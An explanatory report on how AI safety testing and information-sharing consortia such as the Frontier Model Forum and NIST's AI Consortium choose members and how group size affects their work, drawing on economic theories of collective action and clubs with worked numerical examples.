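# Membership criteria and group size in AI safety testing and information-sharing consortia

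## What these consortia do and what it takes to join one

AI safety consortia are standing groups of organisations that test AI models together, agree on ways of evaluating them, or tell one another about threats and weaknesses they have found. Companies formed some of these groups, and governments formed others. Each group has to decide whom to admit and how many members it can have while still being able to agree and act.

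The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit founded in 2023 and funded by its members' fees. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same six that its executive director named in testimony in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability) and that it has a record of handling their risks.

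The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, runs the other body. NIST announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 the agency renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and called for more members. Any organisation with relevant technical skills may apply.

Comparing the two groups by size is a little unfair because their members do different work. The FMF's six members share secrets with each other, while NIST's 280 mostly help write methods and draft standards. Whether a group is too small or too large depends on what its members must disclose.

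No study has measured how membership rules affect an AI safety consortium. The evidence comes from economic theory, laboratory experiments, other industries and the consortia's own published rules. Those rules show what a consortium asks of applicants, but it may enforce something else.

### Three kinds of shared work

In joint testing, two or more organisations test the same model, or each other's models, under an agreed procedure. The clearest examples come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) describes the network as a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network has run at least three exercises, including one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages and a third on AI agents, which carry out a task over several steps.

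Such an exercise mostly requires staff time. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the work involved. Participants documented their test settings, including limits on the length of a model's output, so they could tell whether a difference in results came from the model or the method. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, then debugged code and reviewed the results together. An institute without engineers could have joined, but it could not have contributed much.

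Testers also need access to the model. Testing a public model doesn't require anyone to share anything confidential, but the developer of an unreleased model must give access to outsiders, who may learn of a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

Work on common evaluation methods requires less of members. NIST's consortium has six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early but thorough versions of standards that then go into the private sector's standard-setting process. Another produces templates for documenting datasets and models, and a third looks for gaps in the science of evaluation. A university department can help by reading a draft and explaining where it is wrong, without having a frontier model or revealing anything. It may not even need to be a member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes working groups on biological risk, held every two months,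 that included outside experts alongside the forum's own.

Information sharing is where the secrets come in. The term is easy to stretch, and an issue brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates it from two activities that people often confuse with it:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge. It runs in several directions, and it usually happens before anything has gone wrong.
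- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, and usually a law or an order requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, often under time pressure. The affected developer leads it.

The law determines who must take part in a mandatory reporting scheme, including careless firms. In incident response, the participants depend largely on the incident. Information sharing depends on people being willing to talk, and according to the brief, it quickly loses value if they fear a regulator's penalty, a rival's advantage or a lawsuit. Each additional member could give them another reason to fear one of these.

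The FMF's six firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as who is trying to break into a model and how; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as threat detection, model evaluations and repairs to their own systems, so a firm that used a rival's disclosure to build a better product would be in breach.

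Members have evidently shared material under this agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum also credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no counts or examples that an outsider could check, so this is weak evidence of how well the arrangement works.

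### What an applicant has to show

Technical capability is the most common entry criterion, though the required level varies widely between bodies. For membership purposes, the FMF counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. Suppose the best of those older models scores 60 on a benchmark and today's leader scores 90. A company with a new model scoring 65 would pass. The forum chose this broad definition to bring in more firms that could contribute, but the threshold rises as newer models age. A year later, the model scoring 90 will have been out for 12 months, and an applicant still at 65 would fail.

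NIST asks for expertise in at least one of eleven fields, including security vulnerabilities, psychometrics and economic analysis, so nearly all serious research organisations would meet this requirement.

Some bodies also consider safety conduct. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It must also have review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Because the condition says "may", a firm satisfies it if its process could delay or suspend a release, even if the process never has. NIST's published conditions don't include a safety record, although the agency screens every applicant under internal procedures.

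Consortia can ask members for money, labour or other resources. FMF members commit to taking part in its workshops and funding its safety efforts for at least three years. The forum reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year, which would average $500,000 a firm if fees supplied all of it. That sum would be trivial for Microsoft but an obstacle for a university laboratory. NIST asks for contributions in kind, which can be expertise, models, data, infrastructure or meeting space.

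Members of the NIST consortium also sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with the agency, or in some cases a substitute for it. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreement must name everyone who takes part on a member's behalf, even those who help informally or briefly, and it prescribes the wording a member may use to describe its role in public.

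Nationality can also count, whether or not the rules say so. NIST encourages organisations outside the United States to apply, but entry to its national-security research groups is at NIST's sole discretion and carries extra security requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. In the international network, nationality is almost the only criterion, because the members are governments' own institutes and offices.

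The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026 to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence, is vaguer about who can join. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance and vets applicants. In Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, says one may not want some companies, organisations and "counties" (presumably countries) in the alliance, but he does not name any.

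Lastly, a group may require sponsorship, meaning that existing members must vouch for an applicant. This shifts the work of checking onto the sponsors, who risk their own standing if they choose badly. It also lets members keep a rival out by declining to vouch for it. Neither the FMF nor NIST lists sponsorship among its conditions.

The table compares the four bodies as of October 2026.

| Body | Founded | Members | Conditions of entry | Shared work | Source |
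|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | 6 companies | Frontier capability, safety record, participation, three years' funding | Information sharing, common evaluation methods | Frontier Model Forum |
| NIST AI Consortium | 2023 | More than 280 organisations when announced | Technical contribution, screening, research agreement | Common evaluation methods, draft standards | NIST |
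| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 2024 | 10 (nine countries and the EU) | No public list of criteria; members are government institutes or offices | Joint testing, common evaluation methods | UK AISI |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | More than 100 companies | Vetting by the Linux Foundation | Shared tools for AI safety and cyber defence | Tech.eu |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the three companies are planning a fifth body, a self-regulatory organization called SAFA, modeled on FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reported that the planners had not yet decided who could join.

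Arguments about group size mostly concern the number of members that take part in the work, which is smaller than the number on the membership list. The network has ten members, but UK AISI lists nine participants in the exercise on agents, and the United States is not among them. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders of the exercise on languages. NIST's figure of 280 dates from the consortium's launch and does not show how many organisations were active.

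### Who decides

A decision rule is the share of members that must agree before the group acts. A simple majority requires more than half, a supermajority requires a larger share, such as two thirds, and unanimity requires everyone. Many technical groups instead work by consensus, which usually means revising a proposal until nobody still has a serious objection.

The voting rule determines how much power each member has to block a proposal. In a group of six, a simple majority takes four votes, so three members can block a proposal. Under unanimity, one member can. In a group of 280, a majority takes 141 votes, while unanimity would give every member a veto. Admitting a member is therefore a much bigger step under unanimity than under majority rule.

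The AI bodies publish little about how they make decisions. The FMF has an operating board with one person from each firm, but its annual report gives no voting rule, so an outsider cannot tell whether five firms can overrule the sixth. UK AISI says the international network's members met in San Diego in 2025 to build consensus on evaluation. That approach fits a group of governments that cannot compel one another.

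In NIST's consortium, by contrast, the host makes the main decisions. NIST selects the members and can change the consortium's activities to follow US government priorities. It did so in 2026, when it removed "Safety" from the consortium's name and added innovation and adoption to its goals. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. By October, the page for applicants had replaced most mentions of artificial intelligence with "super intelligence". President Trump has directed the federal government to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

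NIST can probably take in hundreds of organisations largely because this arrangement does not require them to agree. But members have little control over the direction of the work, and an organisation that joined a safety consortium in 2023 now belongs to a broader one.

### Who benefits and who pays

Economists and political scientists have a handful of terms for what can go wrong in a group like this.

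A *public good* is a benefit that many can use at once and that nobody can be shut out of. The FMF's published brief on biosafety thresholds is an example, because any developer can read and apply it without ever paying the forum. A *club good* can also serve many users at once, but the group can exclude non-members. The jailbreaks that FMF members exchange are a club good as long as they stay within the six firms.

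A group can make a finding public or restrict who sees it. In March 2025 the forum proposed three tiers for results from biological safety evaluations: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. Openness carries a risk here that it doesn't in most textbook cases, because a published jailbreak also helps attackers.

*Free riding* means taking the benefit of shared work without bearing a share of its cost. Excluding outsiders from a club good stops them from free riding, but a member can still read every report the others file and contribute none of its own. Membership fees don't prevent this, because a firm can pay them and keep its findings to itself. When asked whether members of the Open Secure AI Alliance would really share with their rivals, Weatherford acknowledged the commercial pressure and pointed to the number of companies taking part and the hundreds more awaiting vetting.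 Those numbers are weak evidence of sharing, because they would include any free riders.

*Adverse selection* here is the tendency of a group with weak entry criteria to attract the organisations that most need its good name and least deserve it. For example, a developer with no testing programme might join an open consortium just to tell customers that it is a member. NIST's rule on public statements looks like a sensible precaution against this. The wording that members must use says that NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses them, which makes membership less useful to a firm that joins only to advertise it.

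*Depth* is how much an agreement requires members to do beyond what they would have done anyway. It depends partly on who is in the group. A rule that members must publish their safety guidelines asks nothing new of a company that published them last year, but considerably more of one that has never written any. If a consortium admits only firms that already meet a standard, and then requires them to meet it, the requirement will look demanding but may not change any member's behaviour.

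## How the number of members affects shared work in theory

Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether large groups do better or worse than small ones. Much of the disagreement arises because they considered different kinds of work. A new member may reduce everyone's share of a reward, add staff and money, or leak information. None of this theory concerns AI, and most of it assumes that members are identical, whereas AI developers and government institutes differ. It is still useful for identifying which benefits and drawbacks change as a consortium grows.

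### Olson's case for small groups

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) makes the best-known argument for small groups. Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, even when all of them would gain, because a member who pays for something shared keeps only part of the benefit. If members benefit equally, one will pay the full cost alone only if its share of the benefit is worth more than that cost.

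Suppose a safety test costs 10 to run and is worth 100 to a consortium as a whole, split equally among its members. In a group of six, each member's share is 16.7, so any one of them would come out ahead by running the test alone. In a group of nine, the share is 11.1, which is still enough. With ten members, the share equals the cost, so no member gains by paying for the test alone, and each further member makes the share smaller.

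Small groups also do too little. Suppose the consortium could run more tests at a cost of 10 each, with the second worth 70 to the group, the third 40, the fourth 20 and the fifth 5. It should run four tests in total. But a member considering only its own share of the value would stop after three tests in a group of three, two in a group of six, and one in a group of nine.

The result changes when some members benefit more than others. A firm that gets 30% of the benefit would run three of these tests regardless of how many others belonged, and the others could use the results without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO. In a consortium with one dominant developer, that developer could likewise do a disproportionate share of the testing.

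If no member would do the work alone, cooperation depends largely on whether members notice each other's behaviour. In a group of moderate size, members may keep contributing because they fear that if they stop, others will too, though Olson thought theory couldn't predict the outcome. In a very large group, nobody notices when one member doesn't contribute, so the group needs what he called selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. If one of the Frontier Model Forum's six firms reported nothing for a year, the other five would presumably notice. A university that reported nothing would be much easier to miss among NIST's 280 organisations, though a consortium could make this more visible by circulating a count of each member's contributions.

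Large groups are also harder to organise. Olson cited a study by the sociologist John James, who found that in a large bank, subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while those that didn't had 14. The bank's secretary told James that it wanted small committees for action and larger ones for gathering opinions. The figures reflect how one bank arranged its committees, so they don't show that being small made the committees act.

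### Test results do not get used up

Olson's arithmetic depends on the total benefit staying at 100 however many members share it. That fits a cartel, where one firm's extra sales come out of another's, but not a test report, because Anthropic has no less of the report after Google has read it. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, challenged Olson's conclusion, and a larger group doesn't necessarily provide less of this kind of good.

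Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, explain the point through "jointness of supply", which a good has when it costs the same however many people use it. If the same test is instead worth 16.7 to each firm regardless of how many firms there are, the total benefit is about 100 in a group of six and about 1,000 in a group of sixty. A firm that spends 10 gets back 16.7 in either group, so a firm willing to run the test in the small group should be just as willing in the large one.

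A larger group is also more likely to include someone willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell imagined computer centres deciding whether to join an early international network, and supposed that one user in a hundred had both the interest and the money to cover the fee. A centre with 10 users has about a 10% chance of including such a person. With 100 users the chance is about 63%, and with 1,000 it is close to 100%.

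Oliver and Marwell also found that a larger group may need fewer contributors, because it has more big donors. Suppose users must raise $125 for shared software. If each will give $5, 25 of them must contribute. If the average is still $5 but a few people will give much more, then by their calculation 15 contributors could cover the cost in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000.

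These calculations treat members as random draws from a population, which is a weak assumption for AI consortia. The Frontier Model Forum started with some of the richest developers in the world, so a seventh member would probably bring less money than the average of the first six. The argument fits an open consortium better, since nobody knows in advance which of several hundred applicants will have a gifted testing team.

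Olson anticipated this objection in a footnote. He accepted that a large group might get a small amount of a cheap good whose cost didn't rise with membership, but he dismissed the case as "surely empirically trivial". Oliver and Marwell seem right that such goods are common. Olson was also right that the group would still get too little of them. If a second test costs 10 and is worth 8 to each firm, no firm will run it alone, and a group of sixty firms will go without a test worth 480 to them in total. So a larger group may do as much work as a small one and still lose more from the work it leaves undone.

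Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found another advantage of size in a model of groups that lobby against each other for a prize. If the burden of effort rises steeply enough, larger groups are more effective even when members have to divide the prize among themselves. For example, if the burden rises with the square of effort, one firm doing 12 units of work bears a burden of 144, while twelve firms doing one unit each bear a total of 12. Testing may be a bit like this, because a small team can work only a limited number of nights. But the result applies only loosely, because a testing consortium isn't competing with another group for a prize.

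### What a firm gets by staying out

A firm may be willing to pay for shared work but still prefer that others do it. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in treaties, which countries are free to ignore. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents a model that jointly determines how many countries sign, what terms they agree on, and what the other countries do. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simpler version, which is easy to follow with invented numbers.

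Suppose a contribution costs a firm 10 and gives 4 to every firm, including the contributor and those outside the group. No firm would contribute alone, because it would spend 10 to get 4. Members of a group decide together, though, and contribute only if they gain jointly. With two members, each would spend 10 and get 8, so they would not contribute, but with three, each would get 12, so they would.

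| Members in the group | Net gain to each member | Gain to one that leaves, if outsiders benefit fully | Gain to one that leaves, if outsiders get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 20 | 0 |

When outsiders benefit fully, a group of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two stop work and the leaver loses its gain of 2. A fourth member would save 10 by leaving and lose only 4, because the other three would continue the work. The number of firms in the industry doesn't affect these gains and losses, so the stable group has three members whether there are six firms or sixty.

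The waste does depend on the size of the industry. With six firms, a group of three produces a total net gain of 42, half of the 84 that all six could produce together. With sixty firms, a group of three produces 690 of a possible 13,800, or 5%.

In this version of the model, the stable group is the smallest one whose members gain from working together. If each contribution gave every firm 1 instead of 4, the stable group would have eleven members, and each would gain only 1. Barrett concluded from this pattern that very large groups can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. A consortium might therefore attract many members because both its demands and its benefits are trivial.

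The conclusion changes if a group can withhold its benefits from non-members, a possibility Barrett's model rules out. In the last column of the table, a firm that leaves gets nothing, so nobody leaves, and outsiders want to join any group that has reached three members. The same arithmetic applies to sixty firms. Partial exclusion can also be enough. A firm that leaves a group of six gives up a net gain of 14, while the other five still produce benefits of 20 per firm. The firm does better to stay as long as outsiders receive less than 70% of that.

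Most countries have joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries benefit from the ozone layer whether or not they join, but the treaty restricts trade between members and non-members, which Barrett treats as its protection against free riders. Another protection is a rule that automatically ends an agreement if too few parties remain. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a plant-protection agreement with this rule that 22 countries signed. One version of the study's model gives a stable group of only three, so either the real agreement requires little of its members or the model leaves out something that keeps them in.

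Barrett warned against applying his results about countries to companies, because companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce. Although a contract can hold a member to its promises, it can't make a firm join.

In AI safety, exclusion can also harm the users of an excluded developer, which the table omits. Withholding a warning gives the developer a good reason to join the consortium, but until it joins, its users remain exposed to an attack that the members already know how to stop. The case for exclusion is therefore stronger for conveniences, such as shared testing software, than for urgent warnings.

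### When one more member costs more than it brings

If exclusion can persuade every firm to join, a group must have some other reason to stop admitting them. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), James Buchanan used the example of a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' bills but makes the pool more crowded. The club should keep admitting people until the next member's contribution just equals the crowding they cause.

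A shared testing facility might cost 360 a year, split equally among its members, with each new member costing every existing member 10 in delays and extra coordination. A sixth member would pay 60 and cost the other five a total of 50, so they should admit it. A seventh would pay about 51 and cost the other six a total of 60, so they should refuse, which makes six the best size. If each newcomer cost each existing member only 0.4, one twenty-fifth as much, the best size would be 30, five times as large.

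The facility can change size too. Essential Scholars (2023), in an introduction to Buchanan's work, explains that he solved for the best pool size and the best number of members together. A consortium that feels overcrowded at ten members might need more engineers rather than a fixed cap on membership.

Crowding hardly reduces the value of published evaluation methods. For a good that never gets crowded, Buchanan found no upper limit on group size, because each extra member shares the cost without reducing the benefit to others. This is the best theoretical argument for an open consortium like NIST's, although reviewing comments from 280 organisations still takes staff time.

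Sharing secrets is different, because each additional member may leak them or use them to compete. For a group like the Frontier Model Forum, those risks probably account for most of the crowding. They also vary a lot between applicants, whereas Buchanan's swimming pool example assumes identical members. A firm that sees attacks nobody else sees could be worth admitting even when the group is too large to benefit from adding a typical member.

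### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

The discussion so far has assumed that every contribution adds to the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that for many shared goods, what the group gets depends instead on the single best effort or the single worst.

The value of joint testing depends mostly on the sum of members' efforts. An institute that tests a model in one more language adds a result that the others lack. The value also depends somewhat on the worst effort, because an institute that fails to record its settings can spoil a comparison, though this doesn't usually ruin the other institutes' results.

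Threat alerts are closer to best effort, because once one firm spots a new attack and warns the rest, it makes little difference how hard the others were looking. Adding members makes it more likely that somebody spots the attack, but it also gives each member an excuse to leave the looking to the firm with the best security team. The best-effort model doesn't fit perfectly, since attackers target different firms and several partial reports may together give a clear account of an attack.

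Secrecy depends on the member with the weakest security. If six firms hold the same unpublished jailbreak, one of them can leak it by emailing it to the wrong person, however good security is at the other five.

Hirshleifer found that groups fall furthest short of the ideal amount when the best single effort decides the outcome, less short when members' efforts are added together, and least short when the weakest effort decides it. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. When the weakest effort decides the outcome, a member that slacks off directly lowers what it receives itself, so it has less to gain from free riding.

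Secrecy may be harder to maintain as a group grows. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's three types to computer security and allows effort to be harder for some members than for others. In a larger group, the most capable member is likely to be more capable, and the least capable member less so. Under the sum rule, the most capable member does the work, so the system becomes more reliable as the group grows. Under the weakest-effort rule, the least capable member sets the level, so the system becomes less reliable. The others have no reason to put more effort into security than that member does, because the extra effort would achieve nothing.

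Varian found that adding identical members made no difference to reliability under the weakest-effort rule. On that view, the danger comes from differences between members, and a consortium could grow safely if it admitted only firms with equally good security. It would still have to know how good each firm's security was, and rival AI developers are unlikely to show each other their security budgets. Barbieri and Malueg studied the weakest-effort case when members don't know each other's costs in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, and even the best outcome they found was inefficient.

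Varian's result also assumes that secrecy depends only on effort. In practice, even careful firms leak information by accident, and thirty careful firms will have more leaks than six.

### Pairs, leaks and votes

The table uses simple arithmetic to give a sense of scale for groups of six members (the size of the Frontier Model Forum), 30 (an intermediate size) and 280 (roughly the size of NIST's consortium at its launch). The percentages are illustrative and do not come from data on any consortium. They assume that members act independently, so one member's leak or vote does not make another's more or less likely.

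| | 6 members | 30 members | 280 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of members | 15 | 435 | 39,060 |
| Chance of at least one leak, if each member has a 2% chance of leaking | 11% | 45% | 99.7% |
| Chance that all agree, if each has a 95% chance of agreeing | 74% | 21% | Less than 0.0001% |

A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This number matters if every member has to negotiate with or come to trust every other. A central office greatly reduces the problem, because 280 members need 280 links to the office instead of 39,060 links to each other.

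If each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of n members leaks it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Oliver and Marwell used the same formula for the chance of finding a willing contributor, so a large group is likely to contain both a willing contributor and a member that leaks. Only members that receive the secret count towards n, so a consortium of 280 that tells six of them has the same risk as a group of six, at least for that secret. Members may also hold back their most sensitive findings as a group grows, which would reduce both the damage from a leak and the value of belonging.

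Real members aren't independent. They may use the same cloud provider or hire from the same security firms, so a single breach could expose several at once. This correlation makes "at least one leak" less likely than in the table, because failures tend to happen together. In the extreme case, the chance of a leak is 2% at every group size, but any leak involves every member.

Correlation has a large effect on voting too. Suppose nine proposals in ten are uncontroversial and each member has a 99% chance of agreeing to them, while on the tenth the chance is only 59%. Each member's average chance of agreeing is still 95%, but the chance of unanimity on a typical proposal rises to about 85% for six members, 67% for thirty and 5% for 280. Conflict between members lowers the chance of unanimity. If whatever pleases one developer tends to annoy its closest rival, the chance for a group of thirty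 could be less than 21%.

A consortium can also stop requiring everyone to agree. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, as in the table, a two-thirds rule would pass more than 99% of proposals at all three sizes. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) analyzed the tradeoff. Raising the share of members that must agree reduces the harm a member expects from decisions made by others, but increases the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. The best rule minimizes the two combined.

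Buchanan and Tullock would choose unanimity if bargaining took no time or effort, because under that rule no member could impose a loss on another. They accept less than unanimity because of these decision costs, which tend to rise with membership. One reason for the rise is that, as Olson noted, a member whose consent is required can hold out for most of the gain, and every other member can try the same thing.

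The best voting rule can depend on the decision a consortium is making. A firm has good reason to want a veto over publishing a weakness in its unreleased model, even if the veto causes delay, because a majority vote to publish could seriously harm it. A majority vote on the wording of a documentation template can do the firm very little harm, whereas waiting for 280 organisations to agree could take years.

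## What entry requirements do in theory

Entry requirements matter because members differ. Some will keep to the rules and others won't, and an application form rarely shows which.

An entry requirement can screen out organisations that would not comply, signal to customers and governments that the members are good, secure contributions of money or work, and limit who learns the group's secrets. One requirement rarely does all four. A fee brings in money but shows nothing about a firm's security. A nationality rule may keep a secret within friendly countries while admitting a developer that has no testing programme.

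### How a requirement separates careful firms from careless ones

Suppose membership of a consortium is worth 60 to any developer. The consortium could require an outside audit of safety testing. The audit would cost a careful firm 20, because it already keeps good records, but a careless firm would have to spend 90 to pass it.

| Requirement | Cost to a careful firm | Cost to a careless firm | Who joins |
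|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 20 | 90 | Only the careful firm |
| Published safety policy | 5 | 5 | Both |
| High fee | 70 | 70 | Neither |

The audit deters the careless firm, which would lose 30 by joining. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of firm make different choices and others can tell them apart by whether they join. The other two requirements cost both firms the same, so they don't distinguish the two kinds of firm.

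A membership fee can keep out careful firms while admitting careless ones. A careless firm with a bad reputation may gain more from the consortium's good name than a careful firm does. If membership is worth 80 to the careless firm and 60 to the careful one, a fee of 70 admits only the careless firm. This is adverse selection, and here the consortium caused it by raising the fee above 60.

Even the audit separates the two firms only while membership is worth between 20 and 90. If a government began buying only from members, membership might be worth 100, and the careless firm would pay the 90 to pass the audit too. This is a better result than screening the firm out if it spends the money on a real testing programme, because it is then no longer careless. But if it spends the money on consultants who know how to pass audits, the consortium admits a careless member.

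Real audits also make mistakes, which makes membership a weaker signal to outsiders. If ten careful firms and ten careless ones apply, and the audit passes nine of the careful and three of the careless, then nine of the twelve members are careful. A customer who learns that a firm is a member should raise their estimate that it is careful from 50% to 75%. If the audit passed nine of each, it would still reject two applicants, but learning that a firm is a member would leave the customer's estimate at 50%.

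Contributions are harder to secure through entry requirements. A consortium could ask each applicant for previously unknown jailbreaks before showing it the members' own collection, which would keep out firms without a security team. But an applicant can meet that requirement once and then contribute nothing for years, so an entry requirement secures continuing work only if members have to keep meeting it.

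Admitting one careless firm can raise the risk of a leak as much as admitting many careful ones. If six firms each have a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 11%. Adding a firm with a 20% chance raises it to 29%, about the same as adding eleven more firms with a 2% chance each. A consortium that can judge security well might therefore grow considerably before it faces as much risk as one careless member would bring.

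### Three conjectures about who should get in

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, asked why some international institutions admit nearly every country while others admit few. They offered three conjectures about membership, based on informal reasoning rather than mathematical derivation. They wrote mainly about countries but thought most of the analysis would also apply to other organisations.

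They expected membership to be more restrictive where the enforcement problem is more severe, meaning that members have more to gain by breaking the rules. One reason is that excluding outsiders discourages free riding. Another is that a rule-breaker can harm members other than its victim, because punishing it may force the others to suspend cooperation among themselves.

Joint testing of a public model poses only a mild enforcement problem, because an institute that skips its share leaves a visible gap in the results. In information sharing, a firm can withhold a new jailbreak for months without anyone knowing. If five firms discover that the sixth has been misusing their reports, their quickest remedy may be to stop reporting, but then they also lose each other's reports. This conjecture therefore supports tighter entry requirements for information sharing. Where members have no incentive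 to cheat, as with many technical standards, Koremenos and colleagues expected open membership, which is roughly what NIST's consortium has.

Koremenos and colleagues also expected membership to be more restrictive where members are unsure of one another's preferences. They wrote that "when the price of membership is too low, membership is not informative." The reasoning is the same as in the audit example. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires applicants to bring important economic rules into line with its own, and NATO requires them to meet political and military conditions, so countries that don't intend to cooperate have less reason to apply.

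In joint testing, it may be unclear whether a developer wants testers to find faults or just wants to say that they looked. A developer with something to hide would find it harder to accept a requirement to provide an unreleased model and let the testers publish what they find. In information sharing, members need to know whether an applicant will use a warning to repair its own systems or to study a rival's. A signed confidentiality agreement doesn't help much, because both kinds of applicant would sign one. A record of warning other firms about flaws is better evidence, because it takes time to build.

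Koremenos and colleagues pointed out that membership rules may reduce uncertainty about what members want but not about how the world works. A consortium could admit only sincere developers and still not know whether its test detects dangerous capabilities.

The remaining conjecture favours larger groups when members face a distribution problem, meaning that several agreements would benefit them all but each divides the gains differently. With only two rivals, one's relative gain is the other's relative loss. Koremenos and colleagues argued that relative gains matter less as more members join, and that a larger group has more opportunities for trades.

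If two developers test each other's models, every fault published about one firm's model helps the other firm. With eight developers, each firm's faults appear alongside everyone else's, and the firms can bargain so that, for example, one gets its preferred software and another its choice of languages. In information sharing, a firm with many users may see more attacks than its partner and resent giving more than it gets. A third member with an excellent security team might give that firm useful information in return, even if the original partner never does.

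For information sharing, two conjectures support a small group and one supports a larger group. Koremenos and colleagues considered each factor separately and gave no way to weigh them against each other. Enforcement probably matters most when the information is secret, because a consortium can correct an unfair division of the work later but can't take back what an expelled member has already read.

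### Starting with the most willing

A consortium can also choose the order in which it admits members. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that a group that starts with the members most committed to cooperation and admits others later can reach a deeper agreement than one that starts with everybody. In the paper's model, members choose a single policy for the whole group by a two-thirds majority vote.

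An invented example shows how the order can matter. Eleven developers must agree on the minimum number of weeks to test a model before release. The keenest wants eleven weeks, the next ten, and so on down to the last, which wants one. They start with no requirement and vote on changing it one week at a time.

| Founding members | Decision rule | Weeks required at the start | Weeks required once all eleven belong |
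|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | Two thirds | 4 | 4 |
| The five keenest | Two thirds | 8 | 8 |
| All eleven | Simple majority | 6 | 6 |
| The five keenest | Simple majority | 9 | 6 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the same eleven developers end up with twice as much testing if the five keenest start first than if all eleven start together. Changing the requirement takes eight votes, and only seven members want less than eight weeks of testing, so the latecomers can't lower it. Under a simple majority, seven votes are enough, and starting with the keenest five no longer leads to more testing. A consortium that plans to grow should therefore settle its decision rule before it admits the reluctant members.

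The example assumes that a developer wanting one week of testing would join a group that requires eight weeks. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objected to this assumption in voting models because a country that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign it. Admitting willing developers first works only if membership is valuable enough to attract the others later, or if the others become more willing over time.

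Growth can cause problems even for a group that started well. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on the WTO and the trade agreement that preceded it, examines whether a body that decides by consensus becomes less able to promote cooperation as it admits members. In the testing example, consensus would let any founder block a cut to the eight weeks, but it would also let the most reluctant developer block every increase. That is a serious drawback in AI, where a test that was demanding last year may be easy now.

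### When members can promise different amounts

Gilligan disagreed with Downs and colleagues on a more basic point, arguing that the supposed trade-off between breadth (the number of members) and depth comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. He asked why two countries that have agreed to pollute very little should pollute more because a third joins. The third wants to keep its own pollution high and gains nothing from theirs.

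In a model of treaty-making, one country proposes a different pollution limit for each country it invites. Without a treaty, four countries in one example would each choose to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth, more reluctant country would choose to emit 2, for a total of 6.

| | All five in the treaty | The reluctant country left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
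| Each of the three other willing countries | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant country | 1.34 | 2.00 |
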